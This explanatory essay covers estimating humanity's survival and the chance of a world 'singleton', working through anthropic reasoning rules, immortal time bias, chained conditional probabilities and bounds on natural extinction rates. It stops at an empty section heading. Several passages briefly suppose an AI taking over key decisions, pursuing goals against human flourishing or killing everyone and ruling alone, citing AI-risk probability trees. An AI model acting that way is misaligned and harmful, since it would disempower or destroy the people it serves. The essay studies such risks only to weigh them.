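# Estimating the Chances of Human Survival and of a Singleton: Anthropic Reasoning and the Choice of Which Risks to Prioritise

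## What is being estimated, and the ideas it requires

Anthropic reasoning is the study of what observers can infer from the fact that they exist, and from where and when they exist. The cosmologist Brandon Carter coined the term "anthropic principle" in 1974. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* recounts that he came to regret the term, because the subject concerns observers of any kind, not humans in particular. Physicists use such reasoning to interpret features of the universe that seem finely adjusted for life. Philosophers have also used it to ask how long humanity is likely to last.

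Someone who has to divide money or effort among nuclear war, engineered pandemics, advanced artificial intelligence and other dangers to humanity as a whole needs estimates of several probabilities. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that these catastrophes are so large that even a tiny cut in their probability could plausibly have very high expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. To compare such cuts, that person needs the probability that humanity survives. They also need the probability that the world comes under a single highest authority, a "singleton", because a singleton could end an arms race but could also become harmful with no rival left to correct it. Each event affects how likely the other is, so they also need the probability of survival given a singleton and the probability of a singleton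 given survival.

### Survival, existential catastrophe and trajectory

The meaning of "human survival" depends on who has to survive. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, finds no clear agreement on what "humanity" means in debates about its extinction. Greaves finds two faults in the obvious definition of extinction, the end of the human species. First, every species ends at some point, if only because the universe will run down, so only an early extinction can be a catastrophe. Second, Homo sapiens could evolve into another species, or give way to genetically altered people or to AI systems that were both intelligent and sentient, without anything having gone wrong. In a passage that *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes, the philosopher Toby Ord similarly counts any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to as part of "humanity".

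Survival here means that humanity or its descendants still exist at a stated date. The date replaces the vague word "early", and a forecast needs one because survival to 2100 and survival for a million years have very different probabilities. The definition deliberately requires nothing beyond existence, so it includes both ten thousand subsistence farmers on a ruined planet and a rich civilisation that never left Earth.

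An existential catastrophe is extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential. Bostrom, who introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, wrote of outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential" (quoted in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*). Greaves lists cases of the second kind: a nuclear war or pandemic after which advanced civilisation never returns, a permanent worldwide tyranny, and a climate so altered that the Earth can support far fewer people for as long as humanity exists. Because humanity can survive an existential catastrophe, subtracting the chance of survival from one gives a figure for existential risk that omits these cases.

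The word "permanent" makes forecasts hard to check. Greaves notes that soon after a global dictatorship took power, no observer could be certain it would last. If an existential catastrophe is defined by what is in fact lost, nobody can say at the time whether one has occurred. She leans towards defining it by the loss of expected value, which people can at least judge from the evidence they have. Her account also shows that how bad extinction would be depends on disputed values. Early extinction is enormously bad on a view that adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives. It may be much less bad, or even an improvement, on views that put great weight on preventing suffering or on the harm humans do to other animals.

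Survival describes the state of things at one date. *Long-term trajectories of human civilization* (2019), by Seth Baum and colleagues, defines a trajectory as the path civilisation takes over the whole period in which it could continue to exist. The paper distinguishes four kinds: things stay much as they are, catastrophe does serious harm, technology transforms civilisation, or civilisation spreads into space. People could be alive in the year 3000 on quite different trajectories, and much of the value at stake depends on which one civilisation follows.

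### Singletons

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) borrows a set theory term for a set with one member and uses it to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The United Nations is not a singleton because it can do neither.

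A world government with both powers would be a singleton, whether it was a democratic republic or a dictatorship. So would a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart, even if it only enforced a few background conditions and its subjects hardly noticed it. Bostrom also allows for a singleton with no ruler. For example, a moral code might tell its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people have adopted the code and can monitor one another, those outside it do better by joining, and the code may spread to everyone. If it is detailed enough to produce coordinated action across the whole world, it counts as a singleton. Bostrom also counts a world in which all advanced cultures come to hold fundamentally the same values. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations lay within reach.

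These arrangements can all solve global coordination problems, which makes it useful to have one word for them. But the word is so broad that nobody could date the moment when shared values became an "agency", and it is hard to see how a forecaster could be proved wrong about it. The definition also leaves duration open. Bostrom treats a perpetually stable singleton as a possibility, not a requirement, so two people may both forecast a singleton while one means fifty years of unchallenged rule and the other a billion. A forecast is usable only if it specifies which arrangements would count and how long they must last.

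The singleton hypothesis is the claim that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom thinks it is more likely true than not. The alternative is a multipolar outcome, a lasting world order with several independent powers and none above them. The hypothesis would be true even if an AI system killed everyone and then ruled alone. Whether that future also counts as survival depends on whether the AI system is one of humanity's "descendants", so two forecasters who expect the same events can give very different chances of survival.

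### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another holds, and people often confuse the probability of A given B with the probability of B given A. Suppose, for illustration, that there are a hundred equally likely futures and a singleton forms in 40 of them. Humanity survives to the year 3000 in 30 of those 40, and in 30 of the 60 without a singleton. The probability of survival given a singleton is then 30/40, or 0.75. Humanity survives in 60 futures in total, and 30 of those contain a singleton, so the probability of a singleton given survival is 30/60, or 0.5.

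Bayes' rule gets from one to the other. Imagine a historian in the year 3000 who knows that humanity has survived but has lost every record of how the world governs itself. Her *prior* is the probability she gave to a singleton before considering the evidence, 0.4. The *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true: survival has a likelihood of 0.75 if there is a singleton and 0.5 if there is none. Her *posterior*, the probability after the evidence, is the prior times the likelihood, divided by the sum of the same products for every hypothesis:

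P(singleton | survival) = (0.4 × 0.75) / (0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5

Learning of survival has raised her probability of a singleton from 0.4 to 0.5, because survival is one and a half times as likely with a singleton as without one. If the two likelihoods had been equal, her probability would have stayed at 0.4. The calculation doesn't show why survival is more likely with a singleton. Singletons might protect people, or peaceful worlds might be the ones that both unite and survive.

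### Deep uncertainty

We can estimate a suspect die's probabilities by rolling it a few thousand times, but we can't estimate humanity's chance of survival this way, because humanity has only one history and the part we want to predict has not happened yet. Even waiting to see the outcome would help very little. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction this century at 1 per cent and another at 10 per cent, and we trust them equally. The first forecaster then gives survival a probability of 0.99, and the second gives it 0.90. If humanity survives the century, Bayes' rule raises our trust in the first forecaster only from 0.50 to about 0.52.

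The usual way to estimate the probability of a one-off event is to find a class of similar events and count outcomes. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes the philosopher Hans Reichenbach on the difficulty that one event belongs to many classes, which give different probabilities. Someone asking how often things like humanity die out might count mammal species, past civilisations, or species with advanced technology, a class with only one known member. The paper holds that probabilities are constructed, as predictions of a model, and denies that the choice of class is really a problem. That may be right philosophically, but it helps less here than in medicine or insurance, where a bad choice of class becomes apparent over the next thousand cases.

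Policy analysts call this situation deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right models of the system, the probabilities to put into them, or how to value the outcomes. Forecasts of survival and of a singleton involve all three problems. There is no accepted model of how a singleton forms, the probabilities lack a track record, and the dispute over how bad extinction would be is about value. Even without data, though, a person's estimates must be consistent with one another. Anyone who accepts a probability of 0.4 for a singleton and the two likelihoods above must also accept 0.6 for survival, and if she finds that figure absurd, she has to change one of her inputs.

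### Observation selection effects

Moreover, anyone alive at the end of the century to score those two forecasters will find that humanity survived, however dangerous the century was. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because evidence can be gathered only where observers exist.

Ordinary selection effects come from instruments. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* borrows an example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington, in which someone catches a hundred fish, all longer than six inches, and wonders whether the pond holds any smaller ones. If small fish slip through the net, the catch is no evidence either way. In the anthropic case, the observer's own existence takes the place of the net. The fact that intelligent life evolved on Earth doesn't show that it evolves easily on similar planets, because every observer will come from a planet where it evolved, however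 rare such life is. Asking every alien whether intelligent life had evolved on its home planet wouldn't help, since all of them would answer yes. Our existence does count against the hypothesis that intelligent life is so improbable that it would probably have arisen nowhere.

### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Correcting for such effects with Bayes' rule requires the likelihood of evidence of the form "I am an observer in such and such a position". Two rules for assigning this likelihood give different results.

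The self-sampling assumption (SSA) directs you to reason as if you were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist in a set called your reference class. In *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias*, a hundred prisoners sit in a hundred cells, of which ninety are blue on the outside and ten are red. A prisoner who knows only this should assign a 90 per cent probability to being in a blue cell, and almost everyone agrees. This holds even if no lottery assigned the cells and the prisoners have been there since the beginning of the universe, because the "random draw" represents their ignorance of which prisoner they are.

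Under the self-indication assumption, or SIA, your existence is evidence for hypotheses in proportion to how many observers in your situation they contain. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) describes this as reasoning as if you had been picked at random from all the observers who, for all you know, might exist. Under SSA, the draw includes only the observers who do exist, whichever hypothesis is true. The difference does not matter in the prison, where everyone knows there are a hundred prisoners. It matters when the hypotheses imply different numbers of observers, as hypotheses about the future of humanity do.

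*The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum, 2000) describes the standard test case, God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see or speak to anyone else. You know all this, and you wake up in one of the rooms.

Under SSA, waking up is no evidence about the coin, because somebody was going to wake up in either case, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2. You then learn that your room number is between 1 and 10. This was certain if the coin landed heads, but if it landed tails, only 10 people in 1,000 have such a number, so the likelihoods are 1 and 0.01. Bayes' rule gives heads a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.005), which is 100/101, or about 0.99.

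Under SIA, waking up is already evidence for tails. You multiply each prior by the number of people, 0.5 × 10 = 5 for heads and 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 for tails, so tails has a probability of 500/505, again 100/101. (Olum's text mistakenly prints "heads" here.) When you learn that your room is one of the first ten, you multiply by the same likelihoods as before, 1 for heads and 0.01 for tails. Both weights become 5, so heads has a probability of 1/2.

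| | Probability of heads, room unknown | Probability of heads, room between 1 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 (about 0.99) |
| SIA | 1/101 (about 0.01) | 1/2 |

Under both rules, seeing your room number raises the odds of heads a hundredfold. They disagree only about the odds before you see it. If God had skipped the coin toss and created both groups, everyone would accept that you were probably in the large group before you saw your number, and equally likely to be in either group afterwards. Olum argues for SIA on the grounds that merely possible people should be treated in the same way as actual ones.

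Olum supports it with a thought experiment in which nobody is created and a large pool of volunteers waits in separate rooms. Under one protocol, the experimenter tosses a coin and picks ten people at random if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. If she picks you, that is strong evidence of tails, and the SIA figures are correct. Under the other, she has promised to include you whatever the coin shows, and the SSA figures are correct. Olum argues that creation resembles the random protocol, because there everyone in a numbered room can reason in the same way, while the promise singles some people out. He also points out an awkward consequence of SSA. If tails produces ten billion people, SSA keeps the probability of heads at 1/2 even when heads produces only one person, but drops it to zero when heads produces nobody. Under SIA, the probability falls smoothly as the number of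 people produced by heads decreases.

The case against SIA starts with the objection that it can make one theory overwhelmingly more probable than another before anybody has made a measurement. If two theories of the universe are otherwise equally good and one implies a trillion times as many observers, SIA favours that one by a trillion to one. In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković argue that Olum's defence of SIA fails, though they do not think this forces anyone to accept what SSA seems to imply about the future. No experiment can settle the choice between SIA and SSA, because the two sides disagree about which kind of experiment our existence resembles. An estimate that depends on this choice therefore has to be worked out under both rules.

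Another problem for SSA is where to draw the boundary of the reference class. Olum changes the example so that tails produces ten humans in the first ten rooms and 990 chimpanzees in the rest. You find that you are a human in one of the first ten. If chimpanzees belong to your reference class, SSA gives heads a probability of 0.99, as before. If they do not, you could only have been in the first ten rooms, and the probability of heads stays at 1/2. Under SIA the answer is 1/2 either way, because the extra observers raise the weight of tails by the same factor that they lower your chance of a low room number. It seems strange that your belief about a coin should depend on the mental abilities of animals you know you are not.

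Bostrom's chapter excludes rocks from the reference class but leaves several borderline cases undecided, including Neanderthals, people who have never thought about the question, superintelligent computers and posthumans. He expects many applications to give the same result wherever one draws the line among these cases. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning (2026)* reaches a similar conclusion for a rule with an SSA-like component, provided that the class is large enough for the question. Neither result covers SSA on its own in the chimpanzee case. Forecasts about humanity can come close to that case, because most of the people in a long future might be posthumans or minds in computers, and Bostrom leaves open whether they belong in the class with us.

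To estimate the chances of survival and of a singleton, the estimator first divides the future into outcomes that do not overlap, then considers three kinds of evidence. The first is the historical record, corrected for catastrophes that would have left nobody to record them. The second is our place in human history, which according to the doomsday argument is evidence that extinction is nearer than we think. The third is the absence of visible aliens, which suggests a Great Filter somewhere between dead matter and a civilisation that spreads through space. The estimator then works out how likely a singleton is and how it would change the chance of survival, combines the results with expert judgement, and finally ranks the risks.

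## Dividing the future into outcomes and conditional probabilities

The first step is to fix a date, because estimates for different periods are easy to misread when compared directly. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom 2009) reports that the philosopher John Leslie put the chance that humanity fails to survive the next five centuries at 30 per cent, while the astronomer Martin Rees put the odds of surviving the twenty-first century at no better than 50 per cent. These estimates differ much more than they appear to. If the hazard rate (the probability of extinction in a period, given survival up to its start) stayed constant, Leslie's figure would mean a risk of about 7 per cent a century, and Rees's would give humanity at most a 3 per cent chance of lasting five centuries. Bostrom's own suggestion, that it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent,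 can't be converted in this way, because it has no time limit and includes disasters that people survive.

Two yes-or-no questions about a fixed date, say 2200, sort every possible future into exactly one of four outcomes. The first is whether humanity or its descendants still exist in 2200, and the second is whether a singleton has formed by then. If the second question asked whether a singleton *exists* in 2200, the answer would be no for almost every world in which humanity had died out, except one where something like an AI system still ruled alone. Survival given a singleton would then be close to certain by definition. Asking whether one has formed at any time up to 2200 avoids this problem but can lead to an error about timing, described below.

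### Published divisions of the future

Bostrom sorts futures into four families. The first is human extinction without any continuation, for which he suggests a horizon of a hundred thousand years. The second is recurrent collapse, in which civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. The third is a plateau at or somewhat above today's level of development. The fourth is posthumanity, in which technology or economic growth radically changes the human condition, whether or not anyone alters human biology.

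These families overlap unless someone fixes a date, since a civilisation could collapse twice, stagnate for a thousand years and then die out. Bostrom expects recurrent collapse to give way eventually to another outcome. To continue, it would need a cause strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but too weak to kill everyone. Each cycle also has some chance of ending in extinction or a breakthrough, and unless that chance shrinks towards zero fast enough, the cycle will certainly end. If the chance were 10 per cent per cycle, for example, only 12 per cent of such worlds would still be cycling after twenty rounds.

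Bostrom's division separates survival from extinction at a given date, since humanity is extinct in the first family and not in the other three. It does not separate futures with a singleton from those without one, and a posthuman world could have one supreme power or several. A permanent plateau perhaps comes closest to implying a singleton, because the halt to technological development would have to be global and lasting, and Bostrom's example of what might sustain it is a very stable political system with greatly increased powers of surveillance.

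The four kinds of trajectory that Baum and colleagues distinguish also leave out the singleton question, and they fit the survival question less well. The catastrophe category includes both events that kill everyone and events that only do serious harm, and no date is set for counting survivors. *Long-term trajectories* and *The Future of Humanity* are more useful for subdividing the four outcomes afterwards, because "humanity survives" covers both endless collapse and a settled galaxy.

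*Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024) sets a horizon of 1,000 years. It starts from a large set of scenarios, checks them for consistency and merges similar ones until ten remain. These serve as templates for technology that astronomers might detect elsewhere. The ten scenarios do not necessarily cover every possible future, so anyone who assigned them probabilities that add up to one would be giving every other future a probability of zero.

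### Filling in the table

Three numbers are enough to complete the two-by-two table. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of a singleton is 0.4, the probability of survival given a singleton is 0.8, and the probability of survival without one is 0.7. Multiplication gives the first row, and subtraction gives the second.

| | Singleton forms | No singleton forms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
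| Humanity survives | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Humanity does not survive | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The probability of survival, 0.74, is much more sensitive to some of the three inputs than to others. Raising the probability of a singleton from 0.4 to 0.5 adds only 0.01, because survival is nearly as likely without one. Raising the probability of survival without a singleton from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 0.06. With these numbers, an estimator who cares only about survival should spend little time estimating whether a singleton will form.

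The probability of a singleton given survival is 0.32/0.74, or 0.43. Confusing this with 0.8, the probability of survival given a singleton, can reverse a conclusion. Singletons are slightly more common in futures where humanity survives (43 per cent) than in all futures (40 per cent). A reader who looked only at the 57 per cent of surviving futures without a singleton might wrongly infer that singletons are bad for survival.

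### Whether creating a singleton would help

We can't infer from either conditional probability what would happen if somebody set out to create a singleton. For example, a hundred imaginary worlds might include 60 calm ones, of which 90 per cent survive, and 40 tense ones, of which 50 per cent survive, whether or not they form a singleton. Half the calm worlds and a quarter of the tense ones form one. The 40 worlds with singletons are therefore 30 calm and 10 tense, of which 27 and 5 survive. The 60 worlds without singletons are 30 calm and 30 tense, of which 27 and 15 survive. The chance of survival is 32/40, or 0.8, with a singleton and 42/60, or 0.7, without one. These worlds reproduce the table above, even though singletons don't affect survival in any of them.

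The bias can also run the other way. In his note on singletons, Bostrom suggests that a war fought with weapons of mass destruction could speed up the formation of a singleton, and notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. If danger leads to singletons, they will be most common in the worlds least likely to survive, and comparing survival rates will make them look less useful than they are.

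Attempting to create a singleton is also different from having one. Bostrom warns that using force to create one could be costly and risky where opponents have significant power. If such an attempt fails and ends in a fatal war, the world belongs in the column without a singleton, so the war doesn't lower the 0.8 chance of survival with one. Suppose, again for illustration, that half of all attempts succeed, and that the chance of survival is 0.8 after success and 0.5 after failure. The chance of survival given an *attempt* is then 0.65, below the 0.7 for worlds without a singleton.

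### The timing error

Survival rates can differ between worlds that form a singleton and worlds that don't, even if all the worlds start out alike and singletons have no effect on survival. Imagine 10,000 worlds that each face a constant hazard of 1 per cent a year. At year 50, half of the surviving worlds form a singleton, and no others ever do. The chance of lasting fifty years is 0.99^50, or about 0.605, so about 6,050 worlds reach year 50. Of these, 3,025 form a singleton and 3,025 do not, and about 60.5 per cent of each group survives the next fifty years.

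| | Worlds | Alive at year 100 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever form a singleton | 3,025 | 1,830 | 61% |
| Never form a singleton | 6,975 | 1,830 | 26% |
| Never form one, but alive at year 50 | 3,025 | 1,830 | 61% |

The survival rate in the first row is more than double that in the second because the second row includes all 3,950 worlds that died before year 50, before any world had a chance to form a singleton. Every world in the first row had to survive those years to form one. The gap disappears in the last row, which corrects for this difference.

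The size of the false effect depends on how common singletons are. If a tenth of the worlds alive at year 50 formed one, survival among all worlds without one would be 35 per cent. If nine-tenths did, it would be 8 per cent, because early deaths would make up nearly all of that group. *Evaluation of Time-related Bias With Non-user Control* derives a similar result for one form of this error in drug studies, where the bias grows with the proportion of patients who later switch to the treatment.

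Epidemiologists call the error immortal time bias. Yang, Burgess and Schooling (2025), in *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs*, illustrate it by asking whether winning a Nobel Prize prolongs life. Winners have to stay alive between publishing a discovery and receiving the prize, but the colleagues they are compared with do not. In medicine the effect can be large. Yates, Parks and Dodd (2025), in *Quantifying Potential Immortal Time Bias in Observational Studies in Acute Severe Infection*, describe a study in which patients with a dangerous bacterium in the blood who received a certain scan appeared to die at half the rate of those who did not. Once the analysis counted the time before each scan as time without one, the estimated difference vanished, although the margin of error was wide. The mistake is common even among specialists. *Addressing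 immortal time bias in precision medicine* cites a review of cancer database studies in which nearly 40 per cent of those at risk of the bias did not adjust for it.

A forecaster who simulates many futures, or writes out scenarios, and then sorts them by whether a singleton ever appears will make the same mistake. The two-by-two table can lead to it too, because a world that ends in 2050 has less time to form a singleton than one that lasts until 2200.

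One remedy is to choose an intermediate date, say 2100, keep only the worlds alive then, sort them by whether a singleton has formed, and compare their survival from 2100 to 2200. Epidemiologists call this landmark analysis, and the last row of the table applies it at year 50. Yang and colleagues note that it may give an unbiased answer when the treatment has no effect, but otherwise it introduces a selection bias of its own, which the example does not show. If early singletons protect their worlds, some fragile worlds will reach 2100 only because they had one, while similar worlds without one will already be gone. The worlds with singletons will then be frailer on average, and the comparison will understate the benefit. The result also applies only to worlds that reach 2100, so the estimator must multiply it by the chance of reaching that date. In the example, 0.605 × 0.605 gives 0.37 for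 survival to year 100.

The other remedy is to count years instead of worlds. Each world's years before the singleton go in one group and its years after it in the other, and the two groups are compared by extinctions per year. In the example, the rate is 1 per cent in both groups. This corrects the miscounted years, but the comparison is still biased if calm worlds are more likely to form singletons.

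Defining a singleton by how long it lasts can reintroduce the error. If an order counts only once it has ruled for fifty years, every singleton is guaranteed fifty years of survival by definition. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* warns against the medical equivalent, in which researchers select patients by how long they stayed on a treatment but measure from when treatment began. A forecaster who needs a minimum duration should start measuring survival when that period ends.

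### Chains of conditional probabilities

An estimator often finds the probability for a cell of the table by breaking the route to that outcome into steps. The probability that all the steps happen is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. This rule is exact, but people often estimate the probability of a later step without taking the earlier ones into account.

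Suppose there are six steps, and depending on some fact nobody knows, either all have a probability of 0.9 or all have a probability of 0.3. The two cases are equally likely, so each step has an overall probability of 0.6. The probability that all six happen is the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.3⁶, which is about 27 per cent. Multiplying the six overall probabilities together gives only about 5 per cent, which is too low because each step that happens makes the favourable case more likely. Once the first step has happened, the second has a probability of 0.75, and once both have happened, the third has a probability of 0.84, with later steps higher still. If the steps made one another less likely, multiplying their overall probabilities would give too high a figure.

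Something like this may have happened in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a forecasting contest, which surveyed 42 people about six steps from the invention of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to a catastrophe caused by an AGI out of human control. Multiplying the average answers for each step gave 18.7 per cent, but when respondents estimated the overall probability directly, the average was 23.2 per cent. Among the 14 who considered themselves experts, the figures were 29.6 and 39.1 per cent. People who are pessimistic about one step are probably pessimistic about others, and multiplying the averages ignores that correlation. Respondents may also have had in mind routes to catastrophe that the six steps omit.

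The essay then draws one answer at random for each step and multiplies them together, repeating this 5,000 times. About half the results fall below a 3 per cent risk. The author concedes that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters", since it treats a person's view of one step as unrelated to their view of the next. The two-by-two table also needs the ordinary average, but the headline figure of 1.6 per cent is a geometric mean, which very low results pull down sharply. If the risk is equally likely to be 1 or 49 per cent, the probability of catastrophe is 25 per cent, but the geometric mean is 7 per cent.

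### Missing routes

A chain of conditional probabilities gives the probability of one route to an outcome, but an outcome may have several routes. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, draw a tree with four branching points: whether AI comes to outperform people at all economically valuable work, whether it takes over the main decisions, whether its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start, and, if there is no initial conflict, whether it fails to correct its goals when circumstances change. With a probability of 0.5 at every point, the route through an initial conflict has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent. The route through a later failure adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 per cent, for a total of about 19 per cent. An estimate based only on the first route would therefore leave out a third of the risk.

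Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that their tree excludes accidents and deliberate misuse. The probabilities of its final branches still add up to one, so checking the sum can't reveal a missing route. Their "doom" also includes permanent disempowerment, which people could live through, so the 19 per cent figure does not belong in the bottom row of the survival table. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* has a similar gap because its model assumes that only one AGI is ever built, although containing the first would not guarantee containing the next.

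The same applies to singletons. Bostrom writes that one could form because a single power gains a decisive technological lead, because support for it gradually grows, or because values converge. The probability of a chain of events that ends in a decisive lead is therefore a minimum for the probability of a singleton. The probabilities of the different routes can't simply be added, because one future may contain more than one of them. Growiec and Prettner avoid double counting by considering the second route only in futures where the first has not produced a singleton. For example, if a decisive lead produces a singleton with probability 0.2, and gradually growing support produces one in a quarter of the remaining futures, the total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.4.

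## Using the historical record when extinction could not have been observed

Homo sapiens has existed for at least 200,000 years and has faced asteroids, supervolcanoes and disease throughout. If such hazards had given our ancestors a 1 per cent chance of dying out every century, the chance of surviving this long would have been about 1 in 540 million. The length of our past therefore rules out high rates of natural extinction, including from hazards nobody has identified yet.

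### A bound from survival

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, assume that the yearly extinction rate is constant, which fits the fossil record of many groups of species fairly well. If that rate is m, the chance of surviving T years is e^(−mT). This is also the likelihood of m, given that humanity has lasted T years, and it shrinks as m grows. An upper bound is the rate above which this likelihood is too small to take seriously.

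If the extinction rate is a constant m per year, humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years is e^(−200,000m). Setting this chance to one in a million and taking natural logarithms gives 200,000m = 13.8, so m is 0.000069, or about 1 in 14,000 a year. With a cut-off of one in ten, 200,000m is 2.3 and m is about 1 in 87,000 a year. These are upper bounds on the rate, and choosing an earlier starting point for "humanity" lowers them.

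| Start of the record | Years survived | Yearly rate with a likelihood of 1 in 10 | Yearly rate with a likelihood of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus Homo | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

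The probability that the true rate is higher than a given value depends on a prior as well as on these likelihoods. If all rates are treated as equally likely beforehand, the probability equals the likelihood, so there is a 10 per cent chance that the rate exceeds 1 in 87,000.

At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of natural extinction between now and 2200 is about 0.2 per cent. If the total chance of extinction by 2200 were 26 per cent, as in the previous section's illustrative table, nearly all of it would have to come from dangers that people create.

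Other species provide a check that depends less on our own survival. The highest estimate for mammals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for one species. Homo erectus lasted more than 1.7 million years. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, roughly one every 30 million years. Only large volcanic eruptions seem too frequent to fit the bound of 1 in 87,000 a year. By one estimate, an eruption of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happens every 17,000 years, which would exceed the bound if each one killed everybody. But communities in South Africa thrived both before and after the eruption of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago, the most severe of the past two million years.

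### Why a clean record might mislead

This record is also subject to an observation selection effect. If a species needs 200,000 years to develop science, its first scientists will find that their species has survived for at least 200,000 years, however dangerous those years were.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) gives that name to the set of catastrophes missing from our past because no one would have survived to observe them. Its simplest model, introduced in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007), covers a single stretch of time in which a catastrophe happens with probability P. If it happens, humans survive with probability Q. The chance that survivors find a catastrophe in their past is PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

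In Ćirković and colleagues' example, the probability of a catastrophe in a million years (P) is 0.5, and the probability that people survive it (Q) is 0.1. Of 2,000 such planets, 1,000 suffer the catastrophe, and people survive on 100 of those. With the 1,000 planets that escaped, that leaves 1,100 inhabited planets, of which only one in eleven has a catastrophe in its record. The true probability is 5.5 times that frequency. As Q falls towards zero, this ratio grows without limit, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the record should give us no confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone.

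Even if they are right, the distortion is large only for events that nearly always kill everyone. The true probability can't exceed the apparent one by a factor of more than 1/Q, where Q is the chance that humanity survives the event. For an event that kills everyone one time in ten, that factor is 1.11. They also accept that the problem affects only estimates drawn mainly from the Earth's own history. Astronomers can count asteroids with telescopes instead of relying on craters. The risk from supervolcanoes is harder to estimate without that history, and Ćirković and colleagues regard them as perhaps the best example of the problem, because the Toba eruption may have reduced humanity to about a thousand people. That claim is controversial, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that most species of great ape show no population crash at the time.

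Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test their bounds by asking how likely a 200,000-year record is, given that humans survived long enough to develop the ability to study their past. If this ability arises through a single chance event, the bounds rise by less than a factor of two, even when the event is extremely rare. The one-in-ten bound, for example, rises from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 50,000. The bounds change so little because, when extinction is frequent, the few lineages that become observers do so unusually early and find a short record.

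The record becomes useless only if the ability to do science takes a fixed time of nearly 200,000 years to develop. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. If the extinction rate were 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be about 1 in 500 million (their text gives 1 in 200 million). It would be odd to accept that humans could have been that lucky in surviving but not that they could have developed science early. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

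### The Earth's late formation

The historical record is least useful for vacuum decay, a speculative change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. We could not observe past cases elsewhere, because the light from one would reach us at the same time as the destruction. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) found a way to put an upper bound on its frequency without using our survival as evidence.

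If such events strike any given region once every τ years on average, a region has a chance of e^(−t/τ) of still being intact t years after the Big Bang. The Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If τ were one billion years, a region would be 60 times as likely to remain intact for 5 billion years as for 9.1 billion, so nearly all observers would live on planets older than ours. Tegmark and Bostrom multiply an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date by this factor, then calculate the probability that an observer's planet formed as late as the Earth. This probability is below 5 per cent if τ is less than 2.5 billion years, and below 0.1 per cent if τ is less than 1.1 billion.

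In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Kent (2005) objects that the factor is justified only if a catastrophe prevents planets from forming as effectively as it destroys existing ones. An asteroid, for example, can't destroy a planet that doesn't exist yet. If catastrophes strike only after formation, late planets are as likely as early ones to survive long enough to produce observers, so the Earth's age is no evidence of how often catastrophes strike. The objection does not apply to vacuum decay, which would leave nowhere for planets to form. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for finding loopholes and use the formation date only for vacuum decay. For disasters that would turn planets into black holes or exotic matter, they rely on the planets and old stars that astronomers can still see.

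### Thomas's reply

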